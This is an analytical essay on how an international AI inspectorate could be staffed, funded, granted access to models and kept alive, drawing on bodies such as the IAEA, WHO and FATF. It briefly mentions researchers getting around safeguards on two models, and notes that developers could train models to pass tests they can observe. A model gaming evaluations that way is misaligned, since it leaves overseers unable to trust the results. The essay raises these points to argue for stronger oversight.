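The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no chief whose powers member states could contest, so they control it mainly through appointments. The Secretary-General issued an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates. After UN bodies reviewed the applications, he recommended 40 names to the General Assembly. The Assembly's rules allow no more than two members of the same nationality or with the same employer, and exclude UN staff. Members must also declare conflicts of interest.

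The United States and Paraguay cast the only two votes against the list, but could not stop it because the Assembly decides by majority. The Secretary-General's role also gives the experts some protection, since governments could not send a delegate to fill a national seat. Governments do not edit the panel's findings either. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, they approve the summary of each report line by line, which slows the work and can soften the wording, but makes it harder for them to dismiss the result later.

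The AI panel's members are most exposed to pressure from member states when their three-year terms end, because those who want to continue need the Assembly's approval again. They also depend on what companies and governments choose to show them. The same selection method could work for an AI inspectorate's technical advisers, but its inspectors would also need rights of access.

### Borrowed staff and former employees

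International bodies often rely on secondment, in which a government lends an expert and usually keeps paying the expert's salary. The UN commission that disarmed Iraq after 1991 depended heavily on seconded experts, who had skills the UN could not easily hire, including knowledge of weapons programmes. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's eavesdropping on Iraqi communications to gather intelligence for itself. The reports gave Iraq evidence for its long-standing accusation that the inspectors were spying. That December the Security Council replaced the commission with one whose staff were UN employees.

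An AI inspectorate would probably want to borrow staff from national testing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. If China suspected that a borrowed inspector would report back to London or Washington, it would keep its data centres closed to inspectors. The body could reduce this risk by paying the experts itself, limiting how many came from one country and keeping them off cases involving their own government. Small countries with few specialists would then have less influence over the work, unless the body also trained people.

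The body would also have to recruit from AI companies, because few people outside them have trained a frontier model. Governments already do this. In 2024, Paul Christiano, who had led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Pay is a serious obstacle, because a senior UN specialist might earn the equivalent of $150,000 to $200,000 a year, while companies have offered leading researchers packages worth millions. Much of that comes as shares, and an inspector who still owned them would profit from a favourable report. New staff would therefore have to sell their shares or give up control of them, and stay off cases involving a former employer for some years.

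Moves from the body to companies are harder to police. The IAEA limits most professional staff to about seven years, which brings in fresh expertise but means they eventually need another job. Inspectors who hoped to join a company might inspect it leniently, or take a rival's methods there. Many public bodies impose a cooling-off period for this reason. The European Commission's restrictions on its former president José Manuel Barroso lasted 18 months, and he joined the bank Goldman Sachs in 2016, 20 months after leaving office. The Commission later extended the period to three years for its presidents.

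A ban of six to twelve months on full pay might be enough for technical staff at an AI body, because training methods go out of date quickly and a longer ban would put off good recruits. The chief and senior managers should wait longer, because their contacts stay valuable after their technical knowledge is out of date.

### Do dependent bodies work better?

All these protections make sense only if independence is worth having. In 2005 the American law professors Eric Posner and John Yoo argued that international courts are more effective when they are "dependent", meaning that states set them up for a particular dispute and can decline to reappoint the judges. They thought such judges give the parties a result both can accept, while independent judges are more likely to follow their own ideals or the interests of other countries, and governments then stop using the court.

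Helfer and Slaughter replied that the three tribunals scoring highest for effectiveness in Posner and Yoo's own table were also the most independent: the European Court of Justice, the European Court of Human Rights and the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. They added that states were creating more independent tribunals and using them more often. They also accused Posner and Yoo of choosing a skewed sample and ignoring other causes of effectiveness, such as whether private parties can bring a case.

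They also explained why a government would want a judge it cannot control. Outside judges make a treaty promise more credible, but if they give in to pressure, other states expect cheating to go unpunished and start cheating themselves. This matters most where a treaty demands large changes, protects something all states share, or benefits private parties.

Helfer and Slaughter thought that states should keep some control over judges. Under what they call "constrained independence", states leave individual rulings alone but limit the court in other ways. They can draft precise rules, choose cautious judges, clarify the treaty after a ruling they dislike, or leave. These tools are deliberately slow or difficult to use, because a government should not be able to use them whenever it loses a case.

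One such constraint later led to the Appellate Body's closure. WTO members appointed its judges by consensus, so the United States could block appointments alone. It began doing so in 2017 because it believed the judges had exceeded their powers, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear an appeal. Posner and Yoo could fairly describe this as a powerful state abandoning a court it could not control, but the consensus rule also let the United States close the court to every other member. An AI body could avoid this if its members appointed senior officials by majority vote and let them serve until their successors took over.

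Posner and Yoo worried mainly that judges would make law that states had never agreed to. Inspectors pose less of that danger because they mostly establish facts, such as how many chips a site has and how long they ran. Even Posner and Yoo thought that tribunals are useful when they supply fairly neutral information, and an inspector whom the accused can dismiss doesn't do that. In another respect, inspectors need tighter control than judges, because they may choose their targets and see secrets in the process, whereas a court waits for somebody to bring a case.

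The number of parties also matters. Helfer and Slaughter concede that between two states, dependent tribunals may work as well as independent ones, because each state can retaliate directly. A deal on training limits between Washington and Beijing could therefore use American and Chinese inspectors, just as each side in New START used its own. With 30 or 100 members, retaliation is harder to organise and would hurt states that had done nothing wrong, so the case for independent inspectors is much stronger.

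### Could a powerful body answer to nobody?

Suppose an AI body could order a company to stop a training run. Its officials would be unelected, few outsiders would understand their evidence, and like most international organisations it would probably have immunity from national courts. Immunity stops a hostile government from harassing staff with lawsuits, but it can leave people without a remedy. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and about 10,000 people died. US courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because the UN is immune.

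This is a good reason to make officials answer for their decisions afterwards, but not necessarily to let governments direct them beforehand. A bank that disagrees with a supervisory decision by the European Central Bank can ask a review board to reconsider it and can challenge it in the EU's courts. The supervisors also answer questions in the European Parliament. A company under a pause order could similarly have the right to a hearing within a week, written reasons, and compensation if the order had no reasonable basis. For a body that only published findings, a right of reply and an outside audit of its methods would probably be enough.

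More control by member states would not necessarily make the body more accountable to the public. Bustani answered to his members, and the most powerful of them removed him on grounds that no independent judge had examined. In existing organisations, states have almost never let a secretariat take final decisions, which suggests that they are far more likely to keep too much control than too little.

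That record is less reassuring about information. An AI inspectorate might be the only organisation that knew what every frontier developer was training, and a chief with political ambitions could use that knowledge even without formal power to make decisions. Founders could limit the risk by leaving detailed logs with the operators and sending the body only the results of agreed checks. But inspectors investigating an old suspicion would then depend on the operator having kept its logs.

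## Who pays for the body and who gives it access

A government that lacks the votes to remove the head of an inspectorate can still stop funding the inspections. International bodies raise money in four main ways, and each gives funders a different kind of control.

| Source of money | Who decides how much | How a payer can apply pressure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | The members together | Vote for a freeze, or pay late | IAEA |
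| Voluntary contributions | Each donor | Choose the projects, or stop giving | World Health Organization |
| Fees for a service | Members set the price and customers decide how much to buy | Buy less | World Intellectual Property Organization |
| Payments by the regulated industry | A law, or a deal with the industry | Bargain over rules and deadlines | FINRA, the US brokerage regulator |

### Dues that arrive late

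The IAEA gets its money mainly from assessed contributions. It bases each member's share on the UN's scale of dues, which mostly follows national income. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) gives the largest payer, the United States, a base rate of 25%. For most other members, the agency multiplies the UN percentage by about 0.962, so a country that pays 5% of the UN's budget pays about 4.8% of the IAEA's. The agency divides the cost of safeguards separately. Some poorer members still pay only 88% of their normal share of that cost, and 32 other states make up the difference. An AI body might need a similar discount, because countries without frontier developers would see little reason to pay for inspecting American data centres.

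*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million (about $485 million). Nuclear verification gets €171.4 million, or 39% of the operating part. The total is the same in euros as in 2025, although the secretariat had asked for an increase to cover rising prices. The G-77 (2026), which represents developing countries, pointed out that a second frozen year would mean another 3.8% cut in real terms. By 2027 the agency will be able to buy about 7% less than in 2025. The biggest Western payers have coordinated pressure to hold down the budget since the 1960s through the Geneva Group, as diplomats call it, according to The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026).

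A payer can also withhold money it has already agreed to pay. IAEA members must pay their dues within 30 days of the agency's request or by the start of the year, whichever is later. The EU's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026) reports that by June 2026 more than half the members, including some of the largest, had not paid, and that the agency had enough cash to operate only until mid-August. The United States and China together owe 45% of the budget, and The Korea Times reports that both have increasingly paid late. A member risks losing its vote only when it is more than two years behind on its dues, so a large payer can cause a crisis long before it faces any penalty.

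The chemical weapons inspectorate had less to fall back on. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the inspectorate was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because of unpaid American dues. By October the United States had paid only 20% of the €17 million it owed for the year, an outside expert said in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. The unpaid €13.6 million was about two thirds of the shortfall. The inspectorate had already used up a reserve of €8 million, enough for about five weeks. Its chief said that operations would pause in December, including deployments to Syria, where inspectors had found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons.

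Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in August that assessed dues are an obligation. But he added that he did not find it "illogical" for the United States to withhold money from a UN whose direction it dislikes, according to TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*. Grossi was then a candidate for UN Secretary-General and had reason to avoid offending the United States, whose vote he needed. The head of a body that depends on a large payer's money would have much the same reason.

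### Gifts with conditions

The World Health Organization (WHO) depends much more on donors. In 2020 and 2021 dues made up well under a fifth of its income, and donors earmarked 88% of their gifts for particular purposes. Polio regularly received more than heart disease, cancer and diabetes, which kill far more people. In 2022 members agreed to raise dues in steps until they covered half of the core budget. Before dues reached that level, the United States announced it was leaving, and the other members cut the planned core budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion.

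Political scientist Erin Graham argues in *Money and Multilateralism* (2015) that funding rules help determine who governs an organisation. Where members owe fixed dues, they decide together how much to spend and on what, and the smallest payer may have the same vote as the largest. Where contributions are voluntary but cannot be earmarked, each donor decides how much to give, and the members still decide how to use it. Earmarking gives both decisions to the donor. Staff then have to negotiate separate contracts with individual governments, and the governing body may set priorities that nobody will fund.

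Graham's later book, *Transforming International Institutions* (2023), traces how this happened at the UN. When governments set up a technical assistance programme in 1949, they asked for contributions that weren't tied to a particular country or project. They relaxed such rules in the 1960s, and few expected much to change. Donors began earmarking on a large scale only decades later, and governments never voted on whether to take power away from the governing bodies.

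Earmarked gifts restrict an AI body's spending most when its dues are small. Suppose the body receives $40 million in dues and $60 million in gifts that must be spent on training courses. If its members vote to spend half the budget on inspections, they can spend at most $40 million, and only by using all the dues. With $80 million in dues and $20 million in gifts, they could spend the full $50 million, because the staff could use the gifts for courses and move dues to inspections.

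The IAEA is somewhere in between. Its dues do not cover €159.4 million of the operating work it lists for 2026, more than a quarter of the total planned. Gifts are also less steady than dues: the IAEA's 2024 accounts show that voluntary money fell by 11.4% in a year while income from dues rose by 2%. The founders of an AI inspectorate could accept earmarked gifts for training and research but pay for inspections only from dues. Otherwise a donor could fund tests of Chinese models but not American ones, or the reverse.

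### Fees for a service

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) earns about 95% of its income from fees. An inventor who wants patents in several countries can file one international application through WIPO, for a basic fee of 1,330 Swiss francs before discounts. Inventors and companies filed about 274,000 of these applications in 2024. The United States pays little more than a million francs a year in dues, so WIPO would lose well under 1% of its income if the United States withheld them.

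Fee funding protects the staff from a single angry government, though members still vote on the fees and the budget. It also makes misconduct harder to punish. In 2012 it emerged that WIPO had sent computers to North Korea and Iran, and American lawmakers who objected had little funding they could threaten to withhold.

An AI body would have far fewer customers. If it cost as much to run as the IAEA and developers declared 20 large training runs a year, it would have to charge about $24 million for each. Renting the 50,000 H100s in the earlier example for ten weeks at $2 an hour would cost $168 million, so the fee would add about 14% to that cost. Inventors pay WIPO because they want patents, but developers have no similar reason to want an inspection, and a high fee would encourage them to stay just below the threshold. Fees would work better if developers got something valuable in return,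 such as a certificate they needed to sell their models in member countries.

### A levy on AI investment

Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), counted about $725 billion of capital spending that the four companies planned for the year after their first-quarter results. A levy of 0.1% would raise

$725 billion × 0.001 = $725 million

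a year. This is one and a half times the IAEA's regular budget and nearly four times what the agency spends on verification. A levy of 0.026% would be enough to match the verification budget.

Collecting the money is harder than identifying a source for it, because an international body cannot tax companies unless states give it that power. The US Congress could impose the levy, but the money would pass through the US Treasury, and Congress could later withhold it. The body would depend on the US government for all of its income, whereas the IAEA gets about a quarter of its income from the US.

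Companies can also pay a body directly. Under the treaties on oil pollution, a company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pays into a compensation fund based in London. Governments report the quantities, and the fund bills the companies. This keeps the money out of national budgets, though the fund still needs governments to report honestly and make companies pay. The United States never joined the fund.

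Other governments could charge American companies for operating in their markets. The European Commission already charges very large online platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of their worldwide profit. Amazon and several other companies paid nothing in the first year because they reported losses. Meta and TikTok won a case in 2025 because the Commission set out its calculation in the wrong kind of legal act. An AI levy should therefore apply to spending rather than profit, since some frontier developers lose money. Legislators should also write the formula into the law. American opposition would still be a problem. Canada dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

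Capital spending is an imperfect measure too. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and developers that rent chips would pay only indirectly, through higher rents. If investment in AI fell by half, so would the body's income. A reserve equal to a year of the body's spending would give members time to find other funding and make a withheld payment less damaging.

### The Hassabis proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body that the industry would mostly pay for. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories if the dangers required one. Hassabis hopes other countries would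 build on this to create shared standards.

Hassabis models his proposed body on FINRA, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it and approves its rules. Hassabis wants a "majority-independent board" of leading scientists and other experts, with seats for industry, government and open-source developers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In his essay, he says only that the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives.

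The main argument for industry funding is that good testing is expensive. The body would have to compete with AI companies for staff and pay for a lot of computing. Companies can provide the money quickly and without a yearly vote in Congress. TechCentral reported that the chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI backed the plan within a day and that Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models.

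The main objection is that the companies would capture the body, meaning that its staff would come to serve the firms they test. FINRA has about 3,300 member firms, so it can anger one without risking much of its income. Perhaps half a dozen laboratories would provide most of an AI body's income, so losing one could cost it a sixth of its budget. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, warns, according to TechCentral, that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems" while governments appear to act.

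American drug regulation offers some evidence on both sides. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which used them to hire more reviewers, and reviews became much faster. The agency negotiates the fees and its performance targets with the industry every five years. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that medicines approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than other medicines. The FDA disputed their data. If Carpenter and colleagues were right, the deadlines were enough to give the companies influence over the work without seats on a board. Hassabis's 30 days could have a similar effect once passing the test became compulsory.

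In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) replies that companies already have too much influence without such a body. In June 2026 Amazon's researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. The government restricted both models within about a day, and it is unclear whether anyone independent had checked the claim. Rasser wants a public agency with protected funding, fixed terms for its leaders and a duty to publish or record its reasons in writing.

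He is right that informal influence is worse than a published procedure, but that is a better argument for having an agency than for letting companies fund one voluntarily. A compulsory levy at a fixed rate would raise the same money from the industry without letting any company bargain over it. Neither plan gives other countries much say. As TechCentral notes, no African government would have a voice in the body Hassabis describes, although that body could decide which models reach African markets.

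### Who can cut off the testers

In September 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute lacked access to a new frontier model, a problem that more money would not have solved. The institute is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests frontier models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, but it sees them before release only under voluntary agreements with the developers. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that the institute wrote that month that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

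The Trump administration had "requested" that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not share new models with the institute before release, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The administration lifted the block on 11 October, and the next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

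The 18-day suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June shows that the American government can get a model suspended by issuing an order. The Commerce Department required a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person", including the company's own foreign employees. Lawyers dispute whether export law covers a foreigner using a model that stays on American servers, and one customer sued. Anthropic still complied within days, and an informal request also worked within days.

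Most of an international body's staff would be foreign persons under American law. A similar order could cut off their access to a model in the middle of a test, even if the United States had joined the body and paid its dues. The treaty would therefore need to oblige host governments to license the body's testers in advance, much as a country that hosts an organisation's headquarters agrees to admit its officials. Governments do not always keep such promises. In 2025 the United States refused visas to Palestinian officials who were due to attend the UN General Assembly in New York, despite its agreement with the UN. A body based in Geneva or Vienna could avoid the visa problem, but most of the models would still be in the United States.

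Computing power raises the same difficulty. Renting 5,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $88 million, or 12% of what the levy would raise. The body could avoid this expense by testing on the developer's computers, but the developer could then watch the tests, train its next model to pass them, or cut off the testers' access. Hassabis partly accepts this point, since he wants the body eventually to write its own secret tests. Running models on its own machines would require the body to hold copies of extremely valuable software and protect them from theft. It might also need an American licence to buy the chips.

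Even ordinary office software can give a government control over an international body. The Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him in 2025. Microsoft said it had not cut off services to the court itself. The court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German open-source alternative.

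A legal right to test would be stronger than the voluntary agreements Britain relies on. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model on the European market to evaluate it, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for refusing. Members of an AI body could pass similar laws and let the body's staff do the testing. If the US government forbade a company to comply, it would have to break one country's law or leave the other members' markets.

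## How long the body lasts and how states leave it

A legal right to test models helps inspectors only while the treaty behind it is in force and the state concerned is still a party to it. Both conditions depend partly on the legal basis the founders choose. A legal form that lets them start the body quickly usually lets members end it quickly too.

### Treaties, resolutions and informal agreements

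A body with its own treaty usually takes longest to set up, because governments must negotiate, sign and ratify the treaty, often after a vote in parliament. But members then have legal duties to the body, and a government that turns against it must either withdraw on its own or persuade the other members to dissolve it.

The UN Security Council can move much faster, and its orders bind every UN member. On 3 April 1991 it set up the commission that disarmed Iraq, and the first inspectors arrived about six weeks later. If a body's mandate has an end date, one permanent member can end the body by vetoing its renewal, as Russia did with the team investigating chemical attacks in Syria. If the mandate has no end date, the Council has to vote to close the body, and one veto can keep it open.

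The General Assembly, which decides by majority, created the UN's scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its members within six months. But the Assembly cannot order states to do anything, and a later majority could close the panel.

An informal agreement needs no ratification, so officials can start work as soon as their governments agree, and they can stop just as easily. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated limits on technology exports to communist countries through CoCom, a committee with no founding treaty. They closed it in March 1994, and its successor did not start work until 1996.

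| Legal basis | Example | Time to start | How members can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own treaty | IAEA | 44 months from proposal to entry into force | Dissolve it together, or leave one by one |
| Treaty attached to an existing organisation | International Energy Agency | 13 months from the oil embargo | Majority vote of its board, after ten years |
| Security Council resolution | UN commission on Iraq | Six weeks from resolution to first inspection | New resolution, or a veto if the mandate needs renewal |
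| General Assembly resolution | UN scientific panel on AI | Under six months from resolution to appointments | Majority vote |
| Informal agreement | FATF | Nine months from summit to first recommendations | Stop taking part |

### Two timelines and the pace of AI

Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953. Governments adopted the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957. The agency's first safeguards rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. Comprehensive safeguards came only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970. The IAEA's Board approved the model safeguards agreement in 1971, and Finland became the first country to bring such an agreement into force in February 1972, more than 18 years after Eisenhower's proposal. West Germany and Japan, which had much larger nuclear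 industries, followed in 1977.

In an IPS Journal essay, a former chief of staff at the OECD, the rich countries' economic organisation, argues that governments can move much faster when they want to, citing the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the FATF. Arab oil producers began their embargo in October 1973, and in November 1974 sixteen countries signed a treaty that obliged them to hold emergency stocks and share oil in a crisis. They applied it provisionally from the day they signed, 14 months before it entered into force. The G7 set up the FATF in July 1989, and the FATF issued its 40 recommendations the following April.

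Both bodies saved time by using the OECD's offices and administrative staff. They also started with a small group of similar countries and a narrow job. The IEA went ahead without France, which joined in 1992. An AI body would lack the advantage of similar members. As the IPS Journal essay acknowledges, the Basel Committee works because its members send officials with roughly the same responsibilities, and few countries have an AI ministry, let alone one that can investigate companies.

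Even the fast timelines look slow compared with AI progress. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures that progress by how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. The second figure is a rough lower limit because METR has too few long tasks to measure beyond it.

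This is at least a 270-fold increase in three years, or a doubling about every four and a half months. At that rate, the tasks models can handle would become about four times longer in the nine months it took to produce the first FATF recommendations, seven or eight times longer in the IEA's 13 months, and almost a thousand times longer in the 44 months between Eisenhower's speech and the IAEA's founding. Nobody knows whether the rate will hold, and METR's tasks are mostly in software, but a treaty that takes four years to start should not be written around the models that exist when it is drafted.

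### When a treaty takes effect

Most treaties enter into force only after signing, once they meet a condition set by the negotiators. The condition is usually a number of ratifications, and it can also require ratification by particular states. The IAEA's Statute required 18 ratifications, including at least three of Canada, France, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. This guaranteed that some leading nuclear countries would belong without letting any one of them delay the Statute's entry into force.

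The nuclear test ban treaty, by contrast, required ratification by all 44 listed states that had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the talks before it could take effect. Thirty years later, nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India objected to the list during the talks because it had already said it would not join and the list would put pressure on it.

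The treaty's organisation has therefore worked as a "preparatory commission" since 1996. It has built about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. It provides most of the benefit of monitoring without the treaty being in force, but it cannot inspect a suspicious site. An equivalent body for AI could collect incident reports and compare testing methods for decades while waiting for the right to enter a data centre.

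Negotiators could also make a treaty's entry into force depend on how much compute the ratifying states hold. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change required ratification by 55 states, including industrialised states responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused, the protocol could not meet the emissions threshold without Russia, and it took more than seven years to enter into force. The United States has roughly 75% of AI supercomputing and China 15%, so an AI treaty that required ratification by states holding more than 25% of compute could not start without the United States. If the threshold were above 85%, the treaty would need both countries.

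A rule like the IAEA's is safer. Negotiators could require 15 ratifications, including at least three of the United States, China, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so that the body could start with the three smaller chip powers but without the United States or China. They could suspend limits on training until one or both joined, while the body began its other work.

Provisional application, which the IEA used, would shorten the wait further, but governments have learned to be careful with it. Russia applied the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, provisionally from 1994 and never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitral tribunal still ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

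### What it takes to leave

*Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) compares negotiating exit clauses to discussing divorce before a wedding. Most treaties have an exit clause at the back. Under the default rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state normally has no right to leave a treaty that lacks one, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

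| Agreement | What a leaver has to do |
|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund | Give notice, and leave at once |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Give three months' notice and explain which "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests |
| Paris climate agreement | Wait three years after it takes effect, then give a year's notice |
| Energy Charter Treaty | Give a year's notice, then protect existing investments for another 20 years |

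North Korea used the Non-Proliferation Treaty's withdrawal clause twice. After refusing the special inspection in 1993, it gave notice but suspended the withdrawal the day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave after one more day, saying it had already served the rest of its notice ten years earlier. The other parties have never agreed on whether this was valid. North Korea's safeguards agreement depended on the treaty, so the inspectors, whom it had already expelled, also lost their legal basis for inspecting.

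North Korea faced few consequences at first for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board reported it to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed sanctions only after the first nuclear test in October 2006. The treaty's withdrawal clause gave other governments three months to react but did not specify what they should do, so the delay helped only if they already agreed on a response.

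Three months is slightly longer than the ten weeks of the example training run. A state that gave notice could not lawfully finish an undeclared run of that length before it left, but it could start one the day after it left, on chips it had acquired as a member. Australia addresses a similar problem by requiring buyers of its uranium to keep it under safeguards even if they leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chip-exporting countries could likewise require buyers to accept inspection even after they withdraw from the body. The founders could also require a state that leaves to keep its logs and answer questions about earlier runs for some years, much as the Energy Charter Treaty keeps some obligations in force after withdrawal. But only states that depended on imported chips or still wanted good relations with the members would have much reason to comply.

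### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) has no exit clause. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave with a year's notice, provided it paid what it owed for the current financial year. President Trump gave notice in January 2025. According to the US health department's fact sheet *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, the country formally left on 22 January 2026.

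WHO does not accept that the United States has left, because the United States has not paid about $280 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* (2026) reported that WHO members agreed in May 2026 to suspend the US vote from May 2027 if the dues were still unpaid. The suspension would matter little to the US government, which considers itself no longer a member. Losing access to other countries' data may matter more, since American officials said, according to DW, that they had not yet decided how to replace it.

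The other members suffered more visibly, because WHO laid off nearly a quarter of its staff after its budget shrank. The lack of an exit clause did not preserve funding or cooperation, even though it might look like a strong commitment.

WHO did leave a way back for states that tried to leave. When seven Soviet-bloc countries tried in 1949 and 1950, it treated them as "inactive members". They returned a few years later by paying part of their arrears, without having to join again. *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that WHO's members left Argentina's position similarly open in May 2026. They agreed a text that took note of its departure but did not recognise it. An AI body could likewise leave a state's membership unsettled if its government was likely to change its mind after an election, as long as nobody counted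 the absent state's data centres as inspected.

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 more bodies, 31 in the UN and 35 outside it. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists them. Many of the UN entities are departments or programmes that a member state cannot formally leave, so for these the order means ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. The list includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a common model for scientific advice on AI, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise.

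The IAEA, the IEA and the FATF are not on the list. The United States uses them to help stop other countries from getting the bomb, manage oil crises and cut off terrorists' money. This suggests that an AI body would hold American interest better if it gave Washington something it could not easily get alone, such as inspectors in Chinese data centres. The evidence is weak, because the administration said its review was continuing, and in July 2025 the US energy secretary threatened that the country would leave the IEA unless the agency changed.

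### How often international bodies die

An international body can often survive the loss of a leading member. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that a body is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leave. But the departure of a region's dominant power is associated with survival, and many such powers later return, often after reforms. This correlation may not be causal, since dominant powers may simply leave sturdier organisations. An AI body might fare worse if the United States left, because it would depend on the country for access to models and chips as well as for dues.

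Of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. All 561 had at least three member states, a permanent secretariat or headquarters, and regular meetings and budgets. The 218 that ceased to exist had lasted 23 years on average, and 22% of them had lasted less than ten years.

Only four of the 218 ended because their founding treaty expired. Governments formally dissolved 58, replaced 61 with a successor and merged 40 into other bodies, while 48 faded away through inactivity. An end date is therefore a much smaller threat than members losing interest or preferring to start again. Larger bodies seem safer. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that governments dissolve major organisations much less often than minor ones, and counts 21 deaths of major ones since 1815.

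Organisations with worldwide membership ended much less often than regional ones, and those with several broad functions survived better than narrow ones. Confining an AI body to the largest training runs would make governments more willing to give up their vetoes, but these findings suggest that such a narrow body would be less likely to last. Technical organisations tended to outlast economic ones, while security organisations had the highest risk of ending without a successor. An AI inspectorate would be partly technical and partly about security, so these averages do not show how long it would last.

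An international body can survive without being effective. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) tracked 70 international economic organisations from 1948 to 2013. She classed an organisation as dead in a given year if the standard yearbook of international organisations did not list it or described it as inactive. She called it a "zombie" if it still operated but its members traded less with each other than a statistical model predicted from their size, distance and similar features. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

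Gray's sample covers only organisations meant to promote free trade, and members may trade little for reasons unrelated to their organisation. Still, it is a useful warning that nearly four in ten kept operating without the results they were founded to achieve. Gray found that organisations did better when they could attract good staff and the staff could act without constant political approval. She describes how the Caribbean trade body CARICOM had trouble filling senior posts after conditions worsened in Georgetown, Guyana, where it is based. An AI inspectorate would face harder competition for staff than almost any of her organisations, because AI companies want the same people.

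### Fixed terms and permanent commitments

Most treaties have an end date. Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of agreements for *The Continent of International Law* (2016) and found that over 80% of those on economic matters and just over half of those on the environment had a fixed term. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she argued that states choose fixed terms more often when they are unsure how an agreement will turn out. A permanent commitment is risky if circumstances might make it worthless or ruinous.

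Koremenos's best example is coffee. In 1962 exporting countries agreed on quotas to keep the price up. Brazil and Colombia wanted to preserve their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and did not want to be stuck with small ones. Both sides could sign a five-year agreement because they would bargain again when it ended. Brazil's share of the quota fell from 39.2% in the 1962 agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 one. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), Koremenos concludes that a series of short agreements can support lasting cooperation, and that governments take a vague permanent promise less seriously than a short one they can keep.

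The United States and China would have a similar quarrel over AI. If a treaty permanently froze each country's share of training compute at today's level, China would be accepting a permanent disadvantage. A two-year freeze would be easier to sign and might be quicker to negotiate. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) reports that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one, although part of the difference may be because governments choose end dates for simpler deals.

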